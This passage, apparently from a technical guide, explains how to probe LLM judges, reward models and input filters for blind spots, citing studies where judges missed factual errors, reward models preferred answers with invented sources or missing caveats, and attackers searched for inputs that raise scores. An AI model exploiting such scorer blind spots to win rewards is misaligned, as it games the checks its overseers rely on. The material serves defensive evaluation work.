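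Checking a random sample of the confident verdicts can reveal attacks, because attackers can't influence which ones the operator picks. In the example with 1% of inputs attacked, 10,000 submissions would include 90 confident mistakes caused by attacks. Checking a random 2% of all verdicts would take teachers about seven hours and find at least one of them 84% of the time. It would leave about 88 uncorrected, so it is useful for detecting attacks but not for defending against them. In a competition with a few winners, people can check every winning entry, whatever the judge's confidence.

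## Probe for blind spots in the scorer and in the filter

A tester needs probes to find out which kinds of mistake the scorer overlooks, because an attack success rate or a calibration error doesn't identify them. A probe is a pair of inputs that differ in one known respect, such as a correct solution and the same solution with one wrong digit. A scorer has a blind spot if it ignores a difference that matters or rewards one that doesn't.

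### Damaging and harmless changes

The tester first lists changes that must lower the score and changes that must leave it the same. For an essay judge, damaging changes might include a wrong final number, a missing step or an invented source, and harmless ones might include synonyms or extra spaces. For an image-quality metric, blur is damaging and mirroring the picture is harmless.

The lists depend on the scorer's purpose. Renaming a program's variable from "total_price" to "a" doesn't affect what the program does, but a course that teaches readable code should take marks off for it.

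The tester then builds many pairs for each change and has people check them. For an LLM judge, some pairs should be identical texts, to measure how often its scores differ by chance.

Finally, the tester defines what counts as failure. A scorer fails a damaging probe if the score stays the same or rises. It fails a harmless probe if the score moves by more than a set tolerance, such as half a mark.

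### Early probes of text metrics

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, probed metrics for translations, summaries and other machine-written text. They damaged human-written texts in known ways and checked whether the metric's score fell. One test replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones. The table shows the effect on MAUVE, a metric that compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones, using two different language models:

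| Position of the random tokens | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 |

MAUVE represents each text by the language model's hidden state at the last token. GPT-2 relies mostly on nearby words, so with GPT-2 this representation mostly reflects the end of the text. The probe therefore showed the fault and suggested using another model to fix it.

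In another test, the researchers took the ten most frequent four-token sequences in a collection of Wikipedia text and joined them at random. The results were nonsense, but a perplexity filter would easily pass them because their perplexity was about 4.5, compared with 25.6 for real paragraphs.

For most metrics, He and colleagues compared average scores, which can hide many individual failures. If damage lowers the score by 10 points on 40% of texts and raises it by 1 point on the other 60%, the average still falls by 3.4 points and the metric passes. Counting failures pair by pair avoids this.

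A metric can also pass every probe and still be mediocre. BLEU, an old metric that counts matching word sequences, passed all the translation tests, but newer metrics that failed some of them agree better with human ratings.

### Why a test needs both kinds of change

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested five LLM judges on 2,400 altered answers. Of these, 1,884 contained an error from one of 22 categories, such as a date changed from 1987 to 1887. The other 516 contained harmless changes, mostly paraphrases. GPT-4-Turbo introduced the errors, and students checked them all. On average, the judges missed more than half of the errors.

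The table compares results for factual errors with results for harmless changes. Some judges also received the original answer as a reference. Such a judge misses an error if it gives the damaged answer a perfect score, and penalises a harmless change if it gives the changed answer anything less.

| Judge | Factual errors missed | Harmless changes that affected the score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, asked to explain its score | 54% | 29% |
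| GPT-4-Turbo with a marking rubric | 73% | 4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo with a reference answer | 11% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B with a reference answer | 1% | 87% |

Llama 3 70B penalised 99% of factual errors but also 87% of harmless changes, so its low score for a damaged answer carried little information. The gap was 12 percentage points, compared with 52 for GPT-4-Turbo with a reference answer. A tester who used only damaging changes would miss this and choose Llama 3 70B.

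The rubric had the opposite effect and made GPT-4-Turbo less likely to change its score for any reason. The scale may have contributed, because it ran only from 1 to 3. Widening it to 5 points helped slightly.

Sometimes a judge's explanation mentioned an error but the score stayed the same. The judge had detected the error in those cases, so the operator could try changing the marking instructions before retraining the judge. But Doddapaneni and colleagues found that such cases were only a small part of the misses.

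### Changing both responses

It can be hard to decide whether a change is completely harmless. Putting a response in quotation marks doesn't alter its meaning, but it might justify a slightly lower score. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) mostly avoids this problem by applying the same change to a good response and a bad one. Both may lose a little quality, but the good one should still score higher.

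Researchers applied 28 kinds of change to pairs from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, and tested ten leading models. A few changes deliberately treated the two responses in a pair differently. In RewardBench's maths problems, every correct solution gives its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one gives it under the heading "Answer". When the researchers swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%, apparently because it had learned to prefer the box. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place on 18 of the 28 kinds of change.

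Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. The table gives accuracy before and after the changes:

| Kind of task | Original pairs, ordinary training | Original pairs, paraphrase training | Altered pairs, ordinary training | Altered pairs, paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
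| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrase training reduced the loss of accuracy in every row, but the reduction for safety was misleading. The loss shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 percentage points only because the reward model's accuracy fell more on the original pairs than on the altered ones. A model that guessed at random would show no loss, so a report should give both accuracies as well as the difference.

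The other three rows show a real gain on altered pairs, including kinds of change absent from the training. The reward model might still fail against an attacker, because the researchers designed their changes without reference to any particular model and expect targeted ones to do more damage. Tamber and colleagues later found that paraphrase training added little robustness against search attacks.

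Developers also use reWordBench to compare training methods, as *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) does. A popular test set can become a training target, so an operator should keep some private probes.

### Bad answers that look good

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, which tests reward models on answers that look good but contain a particular flaw. It has 1,203 pairs covering 13 patterns. For 784 of them, lawyers prepared good answers to legal questions, GPT-5-mini inserted one flaw into each, and law students reviewed the results. The flawed answers were on average almost the same length as the good ones, so a reward model's preference for long answers is less likely to affect the result. The other 419 pairs came from an existing test set.

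The table shows how often reward models preferred the good answer for five of the patterns (guessing would give 50%). It gives the range across all eight models tested and the result for one of them, GRM-Llama-3.2.

| Flaw | Range across eight models | GRM-Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented legal sources | 33.9–98.4% | 43.6% |
| One element of a legal test missing | 45.7–78.6% | 67.1% |
| Burden of proof on the wrong party | 87.1–100% | 100% |
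| Necessary caveats removed | 21.4–77.1% | 21.4% |
| Good answer to a different question | 44.8–90.3% | 85.8% |

GRM-Llama-3.2 was right 74.2% of the time over all 13 patterns, but that average does not show its strong preference for answers without caveats. On the 70 pairs that test for this preference, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 32%, which is clearly below chance.

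Such a preference could do more harm in reinforcement learning than in a single comparison. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes how a judge's tendency can become a rule in the model trained on its judgments. For example, a reward model that usually scores answers higher when they omit caveats might produce a chatbot that never includes them.

The benchmark also shows how hard it is to make two answers differ in only one way. In its published example, a tenant facing eviction asks about defences and procedure. The flawed answer adds an invented court case, as intended, but also leaves out the good answer's advice to respond to the court in time and attend hearings. If a reward model scores the good answer higher, the tester can't tell whether the invented case or the missing advice caused the gap in scores.

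### Repairing the reward head

Liu and colleagues also used their probes to repair the reward models without retraining them. Their method, HARVE, works on reward models that end in a linear layer, called the reward head. The rest of the network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers $h$, and the reward head multiplies these by its weights $w$ and adds them up:

$$r=w^{\top}h.$$

For each chosen flaw, the researchers find pairs where the reward model prefers the bad answer. They subtract the good answer's $h$ from the bad answer's, average the differences and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $v$ that represents what the model wrongly rewards. With a single direction, the edit is

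$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha\,(w^{\top}v)\,v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets its strength. With several flaws, HARVE removes the part of $w$ that lies in the space spanned by all their directions.

Suppose a good answer has $h=(1,2)$, a bad one has $h=(3,2)$, and $w=(3,2)$. The good answer scores 7 and the bad one 13. The answers differ only in the first entry of $h$, so $v=(1,0)$. With $\alpha=1$, the new weights are $(0,2)$ and both answers score 4. With $\alpha=1.25$, the weights are $(-0.75,2)$, and the good answer scores 3.25 and the bad one 1.75.

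A strength of 1 therefore removes the direction's effect on the reward head's score, while a higher strength makes the direction lower the score. The researchers chose strengths between 1.10 and 2.50 for all eight models. Strengths above 1 could create the opposite blind spot, where rightly confident answers score too low. A tester should add pairs where the answer without caveats is the better one.

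On the flaws that HARVE targeted, the average share of correct preferences rose from 62.3% to 86.2%, based on calculations from the paper's results table. The paper's text gives a smaller gain of 21.1 percentage points. The text also reports that all eight models improved on the untargeted flaws, but in the table three of them got slightly worse. Seven models improved on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, although the researchers had considered RM-Bench results when they chose the strengths.

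Fine-tuning on the same probes raised the average on targeted flaws only to about 70%. But this was a small training run, with 157 probes and at most 785 ordinary pairs, so it doesn't show that HARVE would beat thorough adversarial fine-tuning. Some of HARVE's directions were estimated from only three pairs, and the experiments did not include adaptive attacks on the edited models or reinforcement learning with them. HARVE looks promising as a quick repair for a known flaw, but there is no evidence yet that it stops an attacker who looks for a different one.

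### Differences that a filter erases

A filter can create blind spots of its own. If it turns two inputs $a$ and $b$ into the same text, then

$$P(a)=P(b)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(P(a))=f(P(b))$$

for every scorer $f$. The two inputs get the same score, however the developers fine-tune or edit the scorer.

For example, two students write a Python function to add up a list of numbers. One writes:

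```python
def total(xs):
    s = 0
    for x in xs:
        s += x
    return s
```

The other indents the last line too far:

```python
def total(xs):
    s = 0
    for x in xs:
        s += x
        return s
```

Given the numbers 3, 4 and 5, the correct program returns 12. The other stops after the first number and returns 3. A filter that replaces every run of spaces and line breaks with a single space turns both into this:

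```text
def total(xs): s = 0 for x in xs: s += x return s
```

If the programs deserve 10 and 2 marks and are equally common, the mark with the smallest average squared error is 6, which is wrong by 4 marks for both students.

Filters can damage formulas in the same way. Suppose two students are asked to write 32 as a power of 2, and one answers 2⁵ while the other answers 25. NFKC, the character normalisation described earlier, turns 2⁵ into 25, so the two answers become identical. A filter that converts text to lower case does the same to "mW" (milliwatts) and "MW" (megawatts), which differ by a factor of a billion.

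The tester can find these blind spots with little compute by running only the filter on each damaging pair and comparing the outputs. If the filter makes random choices, the tester should compare several outputs for each input. An operator could exempt code and formulas from the filter, but an attacker might then disguise other text as code, so the adaptive test has to cover the exemption.

When a change is harmless, the operator wants identical outputs. A filter that strips invisible characters makes a text with them identical to one without. But the scorer then receives the same input twice, so the probe doesn't test the scorer. *Attributing Preprocessing Invariance in Spectral Foundation Models* (2026) describes how researchers studying models that analyse spectra could make this error, crediting a trained network with ignoring shifts in a signal when a normalisation step had already removed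 them. The paper recommends testing the normalisation alone as a control.

A paraphrasing filter's style may also favour some texts. He and colleagues found that metrics based on the language models BART and T5 each gave higher scores to summaries written by the same kind of model. If the paraphraser and judge share a base model, paraphrasing might raise scores for the same reason. The tester can check this by paraphrasing the same essays with an unrelated model and comparing the scores.

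### Compare failures by type

The tester runs the same pairs through the scorer alone, the filtered scorer and the fine-tuned scorer. The invented results below are for a judge, with 100 pairs of each kind and a filter that strips invisible characters and collapses spaces.

| Change | Correct response | Failures, judge alone | Failures, filtered | Failures, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong digit | Lower the mark | 12 | 14 | 31 |
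| Wrong indentation in code | Lower the mark | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Invisible characters | Keep the mark | 80 | 0 | 5 |
| Synonyms | Keep the mark | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| All | | 128 | 128 | 68 |

The filter fixed one fault completely but made the judge useless for marking indentation. These effects cancel out in the totals, so the filter appears to have made no difference. The operator could keep the part that strips invisible characters and drop the part that collapses spaces.

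Fine-tuning nearly halved the total but made the judge worse at detecting wrong digits. Training on typing errors may have taught it to ignore small changes. This judge could be a worse choice than the original for a maths exam, despite its lower total.

### What 300 successful probes can show

Suppose a filtered judge passes 300 probes chosen at random from the cases the operator cares about. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the probes are independent, the probability of finding no failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

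$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01.$$

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but only for the kinds of cases the probes represent. If the 300 probes are divided equally among 13 patterns, each pattern gets about 23, and passing all 23 only shows that the failure rate for that pattern is below about 12%.

A failure rate under 1% may be good enough for inputs from honest users but far too high for a system under attack. If the judge fails on 0.01% of inputs, a tester who runs 300 probes will find no failures 97% of the time, because $0.9999^{300}\approx0.97$. An attacker who makes 131,072 independent tries, the maximum in Tamber and colleagues' larger search, can expect about 13 failures. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, the tester would need about 30,000 probes without a failure.

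Real attacks don't satisfy the independence assumption. An attacker's search tries many small variations on a few texts, so if one doesn't work, the others may not either. But the search also builds on its most promising tries, and can find failures that random sampling would almost never reach. The tester's probes may not be independent either. Ten probes from each of 30 essays may provide much less evidence than 300 probes from separate essays.

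Attacks are therefore better than probes at finding rare failures, but probes make failures easier to explain. After a search has swapped 128 words, the tester may not know which swaps raised the score. A failed probe identifies the fault because the tester knows what changed. For instance, cutting an answer down to its opening words would have exposed the judges that accepted near-empty answers.

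Failed probes are also labeled, because the tester knows which version should score higher. Developers can use them directly for adversarial fine-tuning, and the next adaptive test can use them as starting points for the attack search. The training set should cover several kinds of fault, because training on word edits did little to stop injected content.
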